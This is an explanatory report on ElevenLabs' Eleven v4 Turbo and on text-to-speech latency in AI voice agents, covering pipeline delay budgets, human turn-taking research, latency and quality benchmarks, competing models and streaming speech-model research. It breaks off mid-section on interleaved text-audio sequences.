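# Eleven v4 Turbo and low-latency speech for AI voice agents

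## How a voice agent answers, and how its speed and quality are measured

Eleven v4 Turbo is a text-to-speech (TTS) model, which turns written text into spoken audio. The speech company ElevenLabs released it on 28 September 2026 alongside another model, Eleven v4. ElevenLabs intends the Turbo model for voice agents, which are programs that listen to a person, decide what to say or do, and answer aloud. Businesses use them on customer phone lines, in support bots and for sales calls. ElevenLabs promotes the model mainly on its latency, the delay before it starts to speak.

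A voice agent's TTS model usually accounts for a small part of the silence a caller hears. "Latency" can also mean several quantities, which can differ by hundreds of milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second) for the same audio.

### A phone call, stage by stage

Most voice agents are cascaded systems. One model turns the caller's speech into text, a large language model (LLM) writes the reply, and a TTS model speaks it. The main alternative is a fused model, which takes in audio and produces audio without those separate stages.

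Suppose a caller asks a clinic's voice agent, "Can I move my appointment to Thursday?" The sound travels over the telephone network or the internet to the phone provider's nearest server. A short buffer there evens out irregular arrivals, and a decoder turns the compressed signal into raw audio. Speech recognition runs while the caller is still talking, so most of the transcript is ready by the time they say "Thursday". Telling whether the request ended there is harder than transcribing it.

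The simplest method is a timer that treats the caller's turn as over after a set length of silence. Twilio's *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* (2025), from a company that sells telephone infrastructure for such agents, puts most default settings at around 500 ms. With a shorter timer, the agent answers sooner but interrupts people who pause mid-sentence. Newer detectors use trained models that also consider wording and intonation, so they can respond quickly to a finished question and wait while a caller looks for an order number. But when such a detector wrongly predicts that more speech is coming, the agent stays silent until a back-up timer expires.

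Once the turn is over, the transcript goes to the LLM, which generates its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Software collects the tokens until there is enough text to speak, typically a sentence, and sends it to the TTS model. The model returns audio in chunks, which the phone provider encodes, buffers and carries to the caller.

If the system starts preparing a reply before the caller has finished, it has to empty the audio buffer, stop the LLM, cancel any request to an outside tool, and remove the unspoken reply from the record of the conversation. Twilio notes that the LLM and TTS stages give the system several hundred milliseconds to do this before the caller hears anything. A developer whose system can cancel cleanly can therefore use a turn detector that waits less time before deciding the caller has finished.

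The stages after the end of the turn overlap, which saves more time than any single fast model. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), at Salesforce AI Research, illustrate this with round numbers. If each stage waits for the previous one to finish, the caller waits 1,600 ms, with 400 ms for recognition, 800 ms for the LLM to write its reply and 400 ms for synthesis. In a streaming system, the TTS model starts on the first sentence while the LLM writes the second. This cuts the wait to 900 ms, with 400 ms for recognition, 300 ms for the LLM's first sentence and 200 ms for the first audio. The rest of the reply arrives while the first sentence is playing.

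### Where the milliseconds go

Twilio's guide gives a total delay budget of 1,115 ms for a plain cascaded agent as of November 2025. This covers the time from when the caller stops speaking to when the reply reaches the caller's ear, which Twilio calls the mouth-to-ear turn gap. Twilio presents the budget's figures as median targets for a first launch, not as the best achievable. They exclude the extra time an agent needs to look something up or reason at length.

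| Stage | Target (ms) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's device to the network edge | 40 | 4% |
| Incoming buffer | 30 | 3% |
| Decoding | 25 | 2% |
| Speech recognition, including end-of-turn detection | 350 | 31% |
| LLM, to its first token | 375 | 34% |
| TTS, to its first byte of audio | 100 | 9% |
| Outgoing buffer | 30 | 3% |
| Remainder: hops between services, re-encoding, return journey | 165 | 15% |

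The last row is the total minus the other rows, and the shares are rounded. The table already accounts for the overlap, because the LLM and TTS rows count only the time to the first output.

TTS takes 100 ms of the 1,115 ms total, about 9%, and that is the most a faster TTS model could save. Halving the delay would save 50 ms, less than 5%. A faster model helps more when the old one is slow. Twilio's upper limit for the TTS stage is 250 ms, which would be about a fifth of a 1,265 ms wait if every other stage were on target. Improving turn detection could save at least as much time. Transcription and end-of-turn detection run roughly in parallel, and detection normally takes longer, so a system on the default 500 ms timer exceeds the 350 ms target for that row.

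The total also depends on where the measurement starts and stops. Twilio's second figure, the platform turn gap, has a target of 885 ms and leaves out the trip between the caller's device and the agent's servers. According to Twilio, many vendors publish only internal figures like this one. Twilio has a commercial reason to stress the network, which is its own product, but the 230 ms left out is more than twice the time allowed for TTS.

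A voice agent's measured latency can depend heavily on where timing starts and stops. Qiu and colleagues built a hospital receptionist from a commercial speech recogniser, an LLM on their own hardware and an older ElevenLabs model, Turbo v2.5. They report 755 ms to the first audio: 296 ms for the LLM's first token, 143 ms to complete a sentence and 316 ms for synthesis. These add up to 755 ms, so the total excludes speech recognition and the 700 ms of silence that the system requires before it treats a turn as finished. With the silence added, a caller would wait about 1,455 ms, plus network delay. Synthesis is 42% of the reported 755 ms and 22% of the 1,455 ms.

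### How quickly people answer each other

People leave much shorter gaps. The standard evidence is from 2009, when *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, by Stivers and colleagues, compared ten languages, some from small indigenous communities and some with many millions of speakers. The team spent years videotaping everyday talk on five continents. Each of its ten members picked out 350 question-and-response sequences, according to *Universal Social Rules Underlie Languages*, a Scientific American article co-written by one of the team. For the timing comparison, the researchers used yes-or-no questions and measured from the end of the question to the start of the response. A response that began before the question ended counted as a negative number.

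*Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, a later review, reports a mean gap of 208 ms before an answer across all ten languages. Japanese speakers were fastest, averaging 7 ms, and Danish speakers slowest, averaging 468 ms. English speakers averaged 236 ms. People often answered with no gap at all, which the means don't show. Language Log's *Speaker-change offsets* quotes the original paper's overall median of 100 ms and most common value of 0 ms. Every language's average was within roughly a quarter of a second of the overall mean, and the same factors changed the timing in all ten. For example, people confirmed faster than they disconfirmed, and answered sooner when the questioner was looking at them.

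Some details of the method make these gaps shorter than the ones a phone caller would hear. The review *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* notes that the team counted nods and audible in-breaths as the start of a response. Questions with "what" or "why" also take longer to answer than yes-or-no questions. But the same review finds that speakers take turns faster on the phone than face to face. In recorded American phone calls, Language Log found a median gap of 130 ms when two men were talking and 30 ms when two women were. A more recent study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, put the average at 59 ms. By any of these figures, Twilio's 1,115 ms is at least five times the average human gap.

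Listeners must be predicting the end of a turn and preparing a reply before it comes, because waiting for silence would take too long. Silence takes about 200 ms to recognise, since some consonants contain nearly that much of it, and choosing between two prepared answers takes another 350 ms. Anyone who relied on hearing the other person stop would therefore need about 550 ms, yet in the recordings that the timing review covers, 70 to 82% of changes of speaker happened within 500 ms.

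A 2006 experiment described in the Scientific American article suggests that listeners rely more on words than on pitch to predict when a speaker will finish. Listeners could still tell when the end was near in recordings with the pitch flattened to a robotic monotone, but those who heard the melody of the voice with the words masked did very badly. This favours turn detectors that work from the transcript over timers that register only sound and silence.

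Listeners also draw conclusions from a delay. Felicia Roberts and Alexander Francis of Purdue University played students recordings in which one person asked a favour and another replied "sure", varying only the gap before the reply. Once the gap reached about 500 ms, the students began to rate the person replying as less willing. Roberts and others later found the same tendency among Italian and Japanese listeners. Both speakers in all these recordings were human, so callers may interpret half a second of silence from a machine differently.

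### An experiment with slow virtual agents

*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) tested how delay affects people talking to software. Each of 54 participants spoke in virtual reality with nine animated characters, including a shop clerk, a hotel receptionist and a museum guide. A cascaded system of speech recognition, LLM and TTS generated the replies live, whereas earlier studies had mostly used scripted exchanges, hidden human operators or recordings.

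The characters answered after 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds. The shortest delay was the average time the system needed, and the researchers held replies back to create the other two. During the wait, a character either did nothing, showed a loading icon with a processing sound, or struck a thinking pose and said something like "Hmm, let's see...". Three delays and three ways of filling them gave nine conditions, one for each character, and the pairing of characters with conditions varied between participants. After every conversation, the participant rated the character on six statements.

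When nothing filled the wait, participants' ratings of how quickly the character responded differed between all three delays (1.5, 4.0 and 6.5 seconds). The other five ratings (engagement, general impression, discomfort, competence and willingness to talk again) were worse at 6.5 seconds than at 1.5, but the researchers report no significant difference in any of them between 1.5 and 4.0 seconds. Across the whole experiment, delay accounted for about 42% of the variation in perceived speed, once other factors were set aside, but only 2 to 13% of the variation in the other ratings.

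Afterwards, 31 of the 54 participants chose a character with the shortest delay as their favourite, and 33 chose one with the longest delay as their least favourite. The thinking poses and spoken fillers made the 4.0- and 6.5-second waits seem shorter. They did not significantly improve any other rating, and the loading icon improved none of the ratings.

Maslych and colleagues conclude that delays above 4 seconds significantly degrade the experience, and they advise designers to stay below that. But they tested only three delays, so their data show that 6.5 seconds is bad but not where between 4.0 and 6.5 seconds the experience starts to get worse. The participants were also mostly young (average age 22), were under no time pressure, and could see a face. They pressed a button to use the microphone, so the system never had to guess when a turn was over. That guess causes one of the largest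 delays in a phone call.

The experiment's main limitation for evaluating a fast TTS model is that its shortest delay was 1.5 seconds. Twilio's entire latency budget is shorter than that, so the results cannot show whether callers benefit when an agent answers in 1,000 ms instead of 1,100 ms.

### Inference latency, first byte and first audio

Companies that advertise a fast TTS model may be using any of three measures. Inference latency is the time the model takes to produce its first output, excluding network travel. Time to first byte (TTFB) runs from sending the request to receiving the first piece of audio data, so it includes network travel in both directions. Time to first audio (TTFA), which ElevenLabs calls "time to first speech", runs from sending the text to the first audible speech.

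TTFB and TTFA differ because the first piece of audio data may contain no sound. *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives an example in which the first chunk arrives 100 ms after the request, but the audio opens with 250 ms of silence. The TTFB is 100 ms, but the listener hears nothing until 350 ms, which is the TTFA. If network travel took 60 of the first 100 ms, the inference latency would be 40 ms, and a company could correctly describe the same request as taking 40, 100 or 350 ms.

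Twilio's 100 ms allowance for TTS covers only the time to first byte. Any silence at the start of the audio adds to the delay, so the 250 ms of silence in the example would raise the TTS delay to 350 ms.

Artificial Analysis measures TTFA by dividing the audio into 10 ms windows and finding the first one loud enough to hear, with the threshold set at −40 dBFS (40 decibels below the maximum level of a digital recording). It tests each model once a day, at a random time and with a random English voice. Each test has one unscored warm-up request, followed by 12 scored prompts of 20 to 700 characters. If a provider cannot stream its audio, timing continues until the whole clip arrives, because none of it can be played earlier. If the provider can stream, timing ends at the first audible speech, and later stalls do not count.

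Each of these tests sends the complete text at once. In a phone call, the TTS model receives the text bit by bit as the LLM writes it, and a model that needs a full sentence before it can start makes the caller wait for that sentence. Picovoice's *Text-to-Speech Latency Benchmark* includes this wait by measuring "first token to speech", the time from the LLM's first token to the first byte of speech. This measure is closer to what happens in a call, though it also suits Picovoice's own product, a TTS engine that accepts raw tokens. The result depends partly on how fast the LLM writes, so comparisons are fair only when every TTS engine gets its text from the same LLM.

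### Medians and slow outliers

Response times vary from one request to the next. Half of all requests are faster than the median, or P50, and 95% are faster than the P95. Twilio reports a median of 491 ms and a P95 of 713 ms from internal tests of ConversationRelay, its service for running voice agents, so one response in twenty is slower than 713 ms. If slow responses occur at random, a call with ten replies has about a 40% chance of including at least one. Callers judge the whole call, so the P95 can matter as much to them as the median.

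A few very slow requests can pull the mean far from the typical case. In Qiu and colleagues' tests of their own LLM server, the median time to the first token was 337 ms and the mean was 1,141 ms. One request took 4,327 ms because the model was still starting up. The median describes an ordinary turn better, but the mean is still useful because it reflects occasional long delays like this one. The ElevenLabs stage was far steadier in the same tests, with every measurement between 215 and 226 ms.

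Artificial Analysis's headline time to first audio (TTFA) is the mean over the past seven days. At 12 scored prompts a day, that covers about 84 requests. If 83 of them took 200 ms and one took four seconds, the slow one would raise the mean by about 45 ms. The firm also charts the median and the spread, from the fastest tenth of requests to the slowest tenth. A company's median is not directly comparable with Artificial Analysis's mean, even when both measure TTFA.

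### Blind listening tests

A TTS model can start speaking sooner but sound worse, so latency figures should be reported with quality figures. Twilio argues in its guide that an expressive voice feels faster than a flat one and is worth a few extra milliseconds, but it gives no measurements to support this.

The quality ratings from Artificial Analysis come from blind comparisons, which it calls arenas. A listener hears clips of the same text from two different models, in random order and without the models' names. The listener must play a minimum part of each clip and then choose one, with no option for a tie. The firm equalises loudness and audio format beforehand so that a model cannot win by being louder. Most of the votes come from a paid panel, whose members for English are native speakers living in the United States or Britain.

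One arena, the Provider Voice Arena, uses up to eight of each company's own voices, American and British, male and female. It reflects what customers hear, but a company can do well there by hiring appealing speakers. In the other, the Controlled Voice Arena, every model imitates the same eight professionally recorded voices, which makes it easier to separate the quality of the model from the appeal of the voice.

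A statistical procedure called a Bradley-Terry model then turns the votes into ratings. It gives each TTS model a strength and looks for the set of strengths that best explains who beat whom. Artificial Analysis fixes one model in each arena at 1,000 points and places the rest around it on the standard Elo scale, which originated in chess. On that scale, if model A leads model B by *d* points, the chance that a listener prefers A is

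P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%, of comparisons. A 20-point lead corresponds to about 53%, a difference few people would notice in daily use, and a 200-point lead to 76%. Artificial Analysis publishes a 95% confidence interval with each rating, and a lead smaller than those intervals may not reflect a real difference.

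Arena votes measure only part of what a phone agent needs. Artificial Analysis generates the clips in advance, so a slow start doesn't lower a model's rating, and listeners compare finished recordings instead of holding a conversation. The prompts do include customer service and assistant speech, and the firm calculates separate ratings by category, which are more relevant to a phone agent than the overall score.

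Preference votes can also miss plain errors, such as a misread booking code in a pleasant voice. Artificial Analysis runs a separate pronunciation test to catch these. Every model reads the same difficult sentences, which contain email addresses, file names, measurements, brand names, and words like "wound" whose pronunciation depends on their meaning. Human reviewers mark whether the model pronounced each highlighted item naturally and correctly, and the score is the share of yes answers among all yes-or-no answers.

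## 2023 to August 2026: fast voices and expressive voices as separate products

Until early 2026, ElevenLabs sold its fastest voices and its most expressive ones as separate models, so a developer building a phone agent had to choose between them. The latency figures in this table are ElevenLabs' own.

| Model | Released | Latency claimed | Languages | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo v2 | Late 2023 | About 400 ms | English | Fast speech, including internet phone services |
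| Turbo v2.5 | July 2024 | About 300 ms | 32 | Real-time speech in many languages |
| Flash v2.5 | December 2024 | About 75 ms, plus network and application delay | 32 | Voice agents |
| Eleven v3 | June 2025 (preview), February 2026 (general release) | "Higher latency", no figure | More than 70 | Videos, audiobooks, media tools |
| v3 Conversational | February 2026 | No figure at launch | More than 70 | Expressive voice agents |

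### From 400 ms to 75 ms

In August 2023 ElevenLabs launched Multilingual v2, a model for audiobooks and voiceovers in 29 languages. It was much too slow for a phone call. *ElevenLabs Multilingual v2*, a page from the voice-agent platform Vapi, gives a median of 1,006 ms before the first audio arrived, while Twilio allows 1,115 ms for an agent's whole turn.

Turbo v2 followed late that year, in English only. In *Turbo v2 is here!*, ElevenLabs put the model's latency at about 400 ms, more than twice as fast as the company's first models, and described its quality as on par with Multilingual v2. The release also added 8 kHz mu-law audio, the standard format of many telephone lines, which further increased speed.

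Turbo v2.5 came out in July 2024 and extended the fast tier to 32 languages, including Vietnamese, Hungarian and Norwegian, which no earlier ElevenLabs model had supported. In *Introducing Turbo v2.5*, ElevenLabs promised that English would be 25% faster and the other 31 languages three times faster. Cutting 400 ms by 25% gives 300 ms, the figure ElevenLabs later used. In *Models*, a guide from before the next release, ElevenLabs recommended Multilingual v2 to developers who cared most about quality and Turbo to those who needed real-time speech.

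ElevenLabs released Flash on 18 December 2024 in two versions, the English-only Flash v2 and the 32-language Flash v2.5. It recommended both for conversational voice agents and charged half a credit per character, the same as for Turbo. ElevenLabs' *Meet Flash* gave the speed as "75ms + application & network latency" and said that quality and emotional depth were slightly below Turbo's.

### How long Flash takes in practice

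The 75 ms figure covers only inference, not the network or any delay in the developer's software. ElevenLabs said so at launch, but its later help pages are less precise. *Do you offer an AI model for conversational purposes or for chatbots?* lists Flash at "less than 75ms" without mentioning the network.

In June 2026, Vapi sent 50 consecutive requests to Flash v2.5 and measured how long the first data took to arrive. Vapi's *ElevenLabs Flash v2.5* (2026) reports a median of 197 ms, including network time. A developer who had budgeted the advertised 75 ms for speech would have been 122 ms over, which is more than Twilio allows for the whole TTS stage.

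The Turbo models, by contrast, were faster in Vapi's tests than ElevenLabs had advertised. Vapi's *Turbo v2* (2026) reports 302 ms, against an advertised figure of about 400 ms, and Vapi's *ElevenLabs Turbo v2.5* reports 265 ms, against about 300 ms. Both measurements include network latency. Either ElevenLabs had counted more than inference in its older figures, or it had sped up the models since launch. Either way, comparing Turbo's advertised 300 ms with Flash's advertised 75 ms exaggerates what a developer gained by switching. The advertised figures differ by 225 ms, while Vapi's measurements differ by 68 ms.

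In a March 2026 test from Paris, Flash v2.5 was no faster than Turbo v2.5. Gradium (2026), which sells a competing speech model, sent 100 short texts to each model and discarded the first five results. With the connection already open, the median latency was 257 ms for Turbo v2.5 and 277 ms for Flash v2.5. Gradium had an interest in making ElevenLabs look slow, but little reason to favour one ElevenLabs model over another. Distance may be part of the explanation, since a distant server adds the same delay to both models. ElevenLabs had begun to address this in August 2025, when it announced in *Eleven v3 API* that servers in the Netherlands and Singapore would start handling requests from outside the United States.

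### Why ElevenLabs recommended Flash over Turbo

ElevenLabs' stated reason was that Flash gave "very similar results" to the slower Turbo. But in May 2026, its *What models do you offer and what is the difference between them?* still presented Turbo v2.5 as the choice for developers willing to accept more latency for a better voice. The documentation of Bolna, another voice-agent platform, likewise favors Turbo v2.5, calling it the standard choice for production agents and suggesting Flash only where the delay has to be as short as possible.

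Blind votes mostly support ElevenLabs' recommendation. On 2 August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* rated Turbo v2.5 at 1,098 and Flash v2.5 at 1,081. By the Elo formula, that 17-point gap means listeners would choose Turbo over Flash about 52% of the time. Each rating has a margin of 11 points either way, so the true difference could be close to zero.

Turbo v2.5 also scored slightly higher than Flash v2.5 in Vapi's listening test, 75 to 72 in mid-June 2026, on a scale where a real person's recordings define 100. According to Vapi's *The Humanness Index*, the company clones one speaker's voice onto every model, plays listeners two clips of the same customer support line, and asks which sounds more human. A developer could reasonably have kept Turbo for that small edge, despite the extra 68 ms Vapi had measured. ElevenLabs eventually dropped Turbo v2.5 from its page of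 current models, according to Gradium.

### Eleven v3

ElevenLabs previewed Eleven v3 in June 2025. In *Introducing Eleven v3 (alpha)*, co-founder Piotr Dabkowski wrote that customers in film, games and education had been limited more by a lack of expressiveness than by poor sound quality. They had trouble getting strong emotion, interruptions and believable back-and-forth from the earlier models.

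The main new control was the audio tag, an instruction in square brackets within the text, such as [whispers] or [sighs]. Writers could combine tags, and a separate dialogue mode produced several speakers who reacted to and interrupted one another. In ElevenLabs' earlier voice agents, emotion had come mainly from the choice of voice and the agent's general instructions.

ElevenLabs advised against using v3 in live conversation for two reasons, one of which was latency. Inworld's *ElevenLabs v3 Is Now GA. Here's What Developers Should Know* (2026), from another competitor, cites ElevenLabs' documentation to explain that v3 is slower because it is a larger model and has a higher-fidelity codec, the component that converts between sound and the compact form the model uses. Vapi's *ElevenLabs Eleven v3* (2026) gives a median time to first data of 758 ms, nearly four times Flash's 197 ms.

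The other reason was reliability. The preview needed more careful prompting than earlier models, and its output varied more between attempts. An audiobook producer can redo a bad take, but a caller hears the first one. Faster hardware alone would therefore not have made v3 suitable for phone calls.

The general release, which ElevenLabs announced in its changelog on 2 February 2026, dealt mainly with this second problem. (Vapi and Inworld date it to 14 March, but Artificial Analysis also lists February.) Reeve reports in *Eleven v3 is Now Generally Available* that users in ElevenLabs' own tests preferred the new version to the preview 72% of the time. On an internal benchmark of numbers, symbols and notation in eight languages, the error rate fell from 15.3% to 4.9%. It fell from 16.9% to 0.6% for phone numbers, and from 45.6% to 3.9% for web and email addresses. The new version still got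 17.5% of geographic coordinates wrong.

These errors would be embarrassing in a phone agent, so the release removed one serious objection to v3. ElevenLabs also mentioned lower latency in the changelog entry but gave no number. In August 2026, the company was still advising developers, in *What is Eleven v3?*, to use Turbo or Flash for conversation.

### How much better v3 sounded

The Artificial Analysis ratings of 2 August show what a developer gave up by following that advice.

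| Model | Rating | 95% margin | Price per million characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven v3 | 1,173 | ±12 | $100 |
| Turbo v2.5 | 1,098 | ±11 | $50 |
| Multilingual v2 | 1,097 | ±11 | $100 |
| Flash v2.5 | 1,081 | ±11 | $50 |

Eleven v3 leads Flash v2.5 by 92 points, so listeners would prefer it in about 63% of comparisons. It leads Turbo v2.5 by 75 points, or about 61% of comparisons. Both leads are far larger than the margins of error, but listeners would still prefer the cheaper, faster model in more than a third of comparisons.

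Turbo v2.5 and Multilingual v2 are one point apart in these listener votes, although ElevenLabs had sold Multilingual v2 at twice the price as the model for people who put quality first. In the older generation, a developer who chose speed therefore lost almost nothing that the votes could detect. A larger gap opened with v3, which improved the slow product but did not change the fast ones.

Each company supplies its own voices for this arena, so part of v3's lead could come from more appealing speakers. Vapi's test rules this out by using one cloned voice throughout. In mid-June, v3 scored 76 and Turbo v2.5 scored 75, but those early standings were based on few votes. Turbo v2, for example, had only 102, and Vapi could only place it between seventh and seventeenth. By mid-October, v3 had 1,063 votes and a score of 97, the highest of any model. This larger sample supports Artificial Analysis's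 finding that v3 was clearly better than the Flash and Turbo generation.

### v3 Conversational

ElevenLabs first tried to bring the two product lines together with v3 Conversational, a version of v3 optimised for live dialogue. *ElevenLabs Launches Expressive Mode for AI Voice Agents After $500M Raise* (Anderson, 2026) dates the launch to 10 February 2026, eight days after v3's general release. The model was part of Expressive Mode, a feature for voice agents that combined it with a new turn-taking system.

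ElevenLabs' *Introducing Expressive Mode for ElevenAgents* describes v3 Conversational, a model that keeps track of the conversation across turns so that an agent can sound calmer with a worried caller or more direct when clarity matters. The model covered more than 70 languages, up from 32 for the company's earlier agents. Developers lost some manual control, however. On Bolna's platform, the model ignores the settings for speaking speed, style and similarity to the original voice.

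The announcement gave no latency figure. In an FAQ, ElevenLabs answered "Does it increase latency?" by pointing to the speed of Scribe v2 Realtime, its speech recognition model. That does not answer the question, because fast transcription doesn't mean the voice starts quickly. An ElevenLabs presenter was more direct in a video transcribed in GoTranscript's *How ElevenLabs Expressive Mode Makes Agents Sound Human (Full Transcript)*. He called v3 Conversational "the heavier, more expressive model" and explained that the new turn-taking system makes up for the slower voice by predicting the end of the caller's turn and preparing the reply in advance.

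Coval, a company that tests voice agents and runs a public board of TTS speeds, provided an independent measurement in the summer. It sends requests to each provider's live service around the clock, about 480 a day per model, all in English. Until 3 June 2026, it measured the time to the first chunk of audio. Since then, it has also counted any silence at the start, detecting the start of speech much as Artificial Analysis does, with an equivalent loudness threshold.

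The change reordered the leaderboard overnight. Gradium's model had ranked first in May. Coval and Gradium's *How a benchmark change produced a faster TTS model* (2026) reports that the model's measured latency rose from 171.9 ms to 429.6 ms on 3 June, although Gradium had changed nothing. Its audio had been starting with a median of 225 ms of silence. Gradium then trained a replacement that starts with audible sound. Across the leaderboard, silence made up 28% of the time to first audio. Coval figures from before June are therefore too low to compare with later ones.

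Gradium reports that v3 Conversational had a median latency on Coval's board of 329 ms on 28 August and 320 ms on 8 September, when Flash v2.5's median was 185 ms. The gap was wider for the slowest responses, with a P95 of 393 ms for v3 Conversational and 225 ms for Flash. All these figures assume an open connection, and opening a new one for each turn would add roughly 50 to 200 ms.

Artificial Analysis' *v3 Conversational Quality Elo, Speed & Price Analysis* gave v3 Conversational a rating of about 1,220 on 21 August. That is 139 points above Flash v2.5's rating from earlier that month, which implies that listeners would prefer v3 Conversational in about 69% of comparisons between the two. It is also 47 points above Eleven v3's rating from earlier that month, but this lead is less certain because a recent entrant's rating can still move. By 8 September, v3 Conversational's rating had slipped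 to 1,210, eighth of 92 models, according to Gradium (2026).

By late August, a developer could replace Flash v2.5 with v3 Conversational and get a voice that about two in three listeners would prefer. The switch would add 135 ms per turn, or about 12% of Twilio's 1,115 ms budget. That delay seems acceptable for a support line with upset callers, but less so for an agent that already takes too long to look things up.

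The votes don't measure accuracy, and the evidence on accuracy conflicts. In an August test by Gradium, native speakers judged 500 difficult sentences, and v3 Conversational passed 65.4% of them while Gradium's own model passed 81.0%. Coval's automated check, which transcribes the speech and counts wrong words, found an error rate of 4.3% for ElevenLabs and 4.9% for Gradium. That difference is too small to mean much, because Gradium's rate moved between 4.8% and 6.2% within a single week. Although Gradium chose the sentences for its own test, the result is still a reason to try v3 Conversational on real order numbers and email addresses before putting it on a phone line.

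### Faster and better-rated rivals

By then, other companies had released models that scored well on both speed and quality. This table compares three of them with ElevenLabs' models. The ratings and prices are from Artificial Analysis on 2 August, except v3 Conversational's rating, which is from 21 August. Vapi's column gives time to first byte, and Coval's gives time to first audio on 8 September, as Gradium reported it.

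| Model | Rating | First byte, Vapi (ms) | First audio, Coval (ms) | Price per million characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesia Sonic 3.5 | 1,202 | 128 | 269 | $49 |
| Inworld Realtime TTS 1.5 Max | 1,196 | 337 | – | $26 |
| Inworld Realtime TTS-2 (preview) | 1,189 | – | 170 | $20.80 |
| ElevenLabs v3 Conversational | 1,220 | – | 320 | – |
| ElevenLabs Eleven v3 | 1,173 | 758 | – | $100 |
| ElevenLabs Flash v2.5 | 1,081 | 197 | 185 | $50 |

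Inworld's Realtime TTS-2 is the least favorable comparison for ElevenLabs. It started speaking slightly sooner than Flash v2.5, cost less than half as much, and had a rating 108 points higher, which corresponds to winning about 65% of comparisons. Its rating also matched Eleven v3's, within the margins of error, at about a fifth of the price. In mid-2026, having to choose between a fast voice and an expressive one was therefore a limit of ElevenLabs' product range, which at least one competitor had largely overcome. ElevenLabs did still have a higher-rated conversational model for developers who could accept another 150 ms of delay.

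Cartesia's Sonic 3.5, released in May, returned its first byte sooner than Flash but took longer to produce audible speech. Vapi found that Sonic's first byte arrived 69 ms before Flash's. On Coval's board, though, Flash was 84 ms ahead, because Sonic's audio began with silence. Coval's breakdown for 9 September gives Sonic 3.5 a round trip of 151 ms, the second fastest on the board, followed by 134 ms of silence.

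Inworld (2026) advertised that 90% of requests to its older model, Realtime TTS 1.5 Max, took less than 250 ms, but Vapi measured a median of 337 ms. The two tests may have used different locations or settings, but a median should be well below a 90th percentile. Inworld quoted a price of $10 per million characters in January, while Artificial Analysis listed $26 in August. Either the price had changed or the two sources calculated it differently.

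In July, an even faster model from a company called Palabra took first place for speed on Coval's board, with a median latency of 104 ms. Palabra said in an announcement carried by CIO Dive (2026) that the model's own latency was 35 ms before network overhead. As with Flash, the advertised inference time was well under half the latency measured in an outside test.

The rankings changed quickly. Vapi wrote that its first published standings, led by xAI's Grok TTS, held for about three weeks. On 24 July it added Speechify's Simba 3.2, which went straight to first place. Simba 3.2 also led Artificial Analysis's table on 2 August with a rating of 1,229. Its price was $10, a tenth of what ElevenLabs charged for v3. In Vapi's test it took 428 ms to return its first byte, which was too slow to replace Flash where the latency budget was tight.

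Cartesia's next model, Sonic 3.6, brought back the trade-off between speed and quality. By 8 September it ranked first of the 92 models in Artificial Analysis's arena with a rating of 1,282 (Gradium, 2026), 80 points above Sonic 3.5's August score. Its median latency on Coval's board that day was 440 ms, compared with 269 ms for Sonic 3.5.

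## Research up to 2026: how a speech model starts before the text is complete

The launch announcement, *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026), mentions "a new architecture built for performance" but does not describe it. Other research groups have published detailed papers on how a speech model can start talking before it has the whole text, and how much quality it loses by starting early. These papers are not evidence of how v4 Turbo works.

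### Frames of compressed sound

Digital audio is a long list of numbers. At a sampling rate of 22 kHz, one second of speech takes 22,000 numbers, too many for a large model to predict one by one in real time. Most current models instead predict short compressed frames, which a codec's decoder turns into sound. The codec's encoder creates the training examples by compressing recordings into these frames.

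*VoiceChat-TTS* (Casanova, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name from the chip company Nvidia. The model divides each second of audio into 12.5 frames and builds each frame from 31 tokens. The first token picks a rough match from a table of sound patterns, and each later token corrects part of the remaining error. Together, the 31 tokens replace about 1,760 numbers of raw audio.

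The model produces speech in a loop:

1. It takes in the next piece of text from the LLM, if there is one.
2. It predicts the next frame from the text so far, the frames it has already made and a three-second sample of the target voice. It fills in the 31 tokens over eight rounds, several at a time, which is faster than making 31 separate predictions.
3. The decoder turns the frame into sound. It needs only this frame and earlier ones, so it can start at once.
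4. The system sends the sound to the listener, and the model adds the frame to its history and begins the next.

At 12.5 frames a second, each frame holds 80 ms of speech, so the system has 80 ms to make the next frame while the listener hears the current one. If it regularly takes longer, the speech breaks up. On one RTX A6000, a workstation graphics processor (GPU), VoiceChat-TTS took 7.16 ms to predict a frame and 2.46 ms to decode it, or 9.62 ms in all. With four streams running at once, the total rose to 15.24 ms.

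Researchers usually express this as a real-time factor (RTF), the time a system takes to generate audio divided by the length of that audio. For VoiceChat-TTS it is 9.62 / 80, or about 0.12, and with four streams about 0.19. A system with an RTF below 1 can keep up with playback, but the RTF does not measure how soon the first sound arrives. At an RTF of 0.1, a ten-second reply takes one second to generate, and the caller would wait that full second if the system delivers only finished clips.

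Casanova and colleagues also ran a larger open model, Qwen3-TTS, on the same GPU. It took 20.34 ms per frame, about twice as long as VoiceChat-TTS, but had about half the word error rate (WER), at 1.01% against 2.00%. WER is the share of words that a speech recogniser transcribes differently from the original text. Both models finish a frame well within 80 ms, so a single caller would gain about 11 ms from the faster one. The saving matters more to an operator who wants to fit many calls onto one GPU.

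VoiceChat-TTS can also keep running for a whole conversation, which Qwen3-TTS was not designed to do. It generates silence while the caller speaks and stops mid-sentence when it receives an interruption signal. In 200 staged interruptions, it fell silent an average of 228 ms after the caller began to speak, or 90 ms when the software also forced in a frame of silence. Its imitation of a speaker who was not in its training data became less accurate in longer conversations. A software measure of similarity to the original voice fell from 0.757 for one turn to 0.685 for four.

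### Mixing text and audio in one sequence

Early speech models of this kind took in the whole text before producing any audio. Interleaving alternates text and audio in a single sequence, so the model can speak the first words while the LLM writes the next ones. This removes most of the wait for the LLM's first sentence.

The simplest pattern is one piece of text, then one piece of audio. Lian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *dots.tts Technical Report*, use it in a model built by the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The sequence looks like this:

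text, audio, text, audio, …, text, audio, end of text, audio, audio, audio

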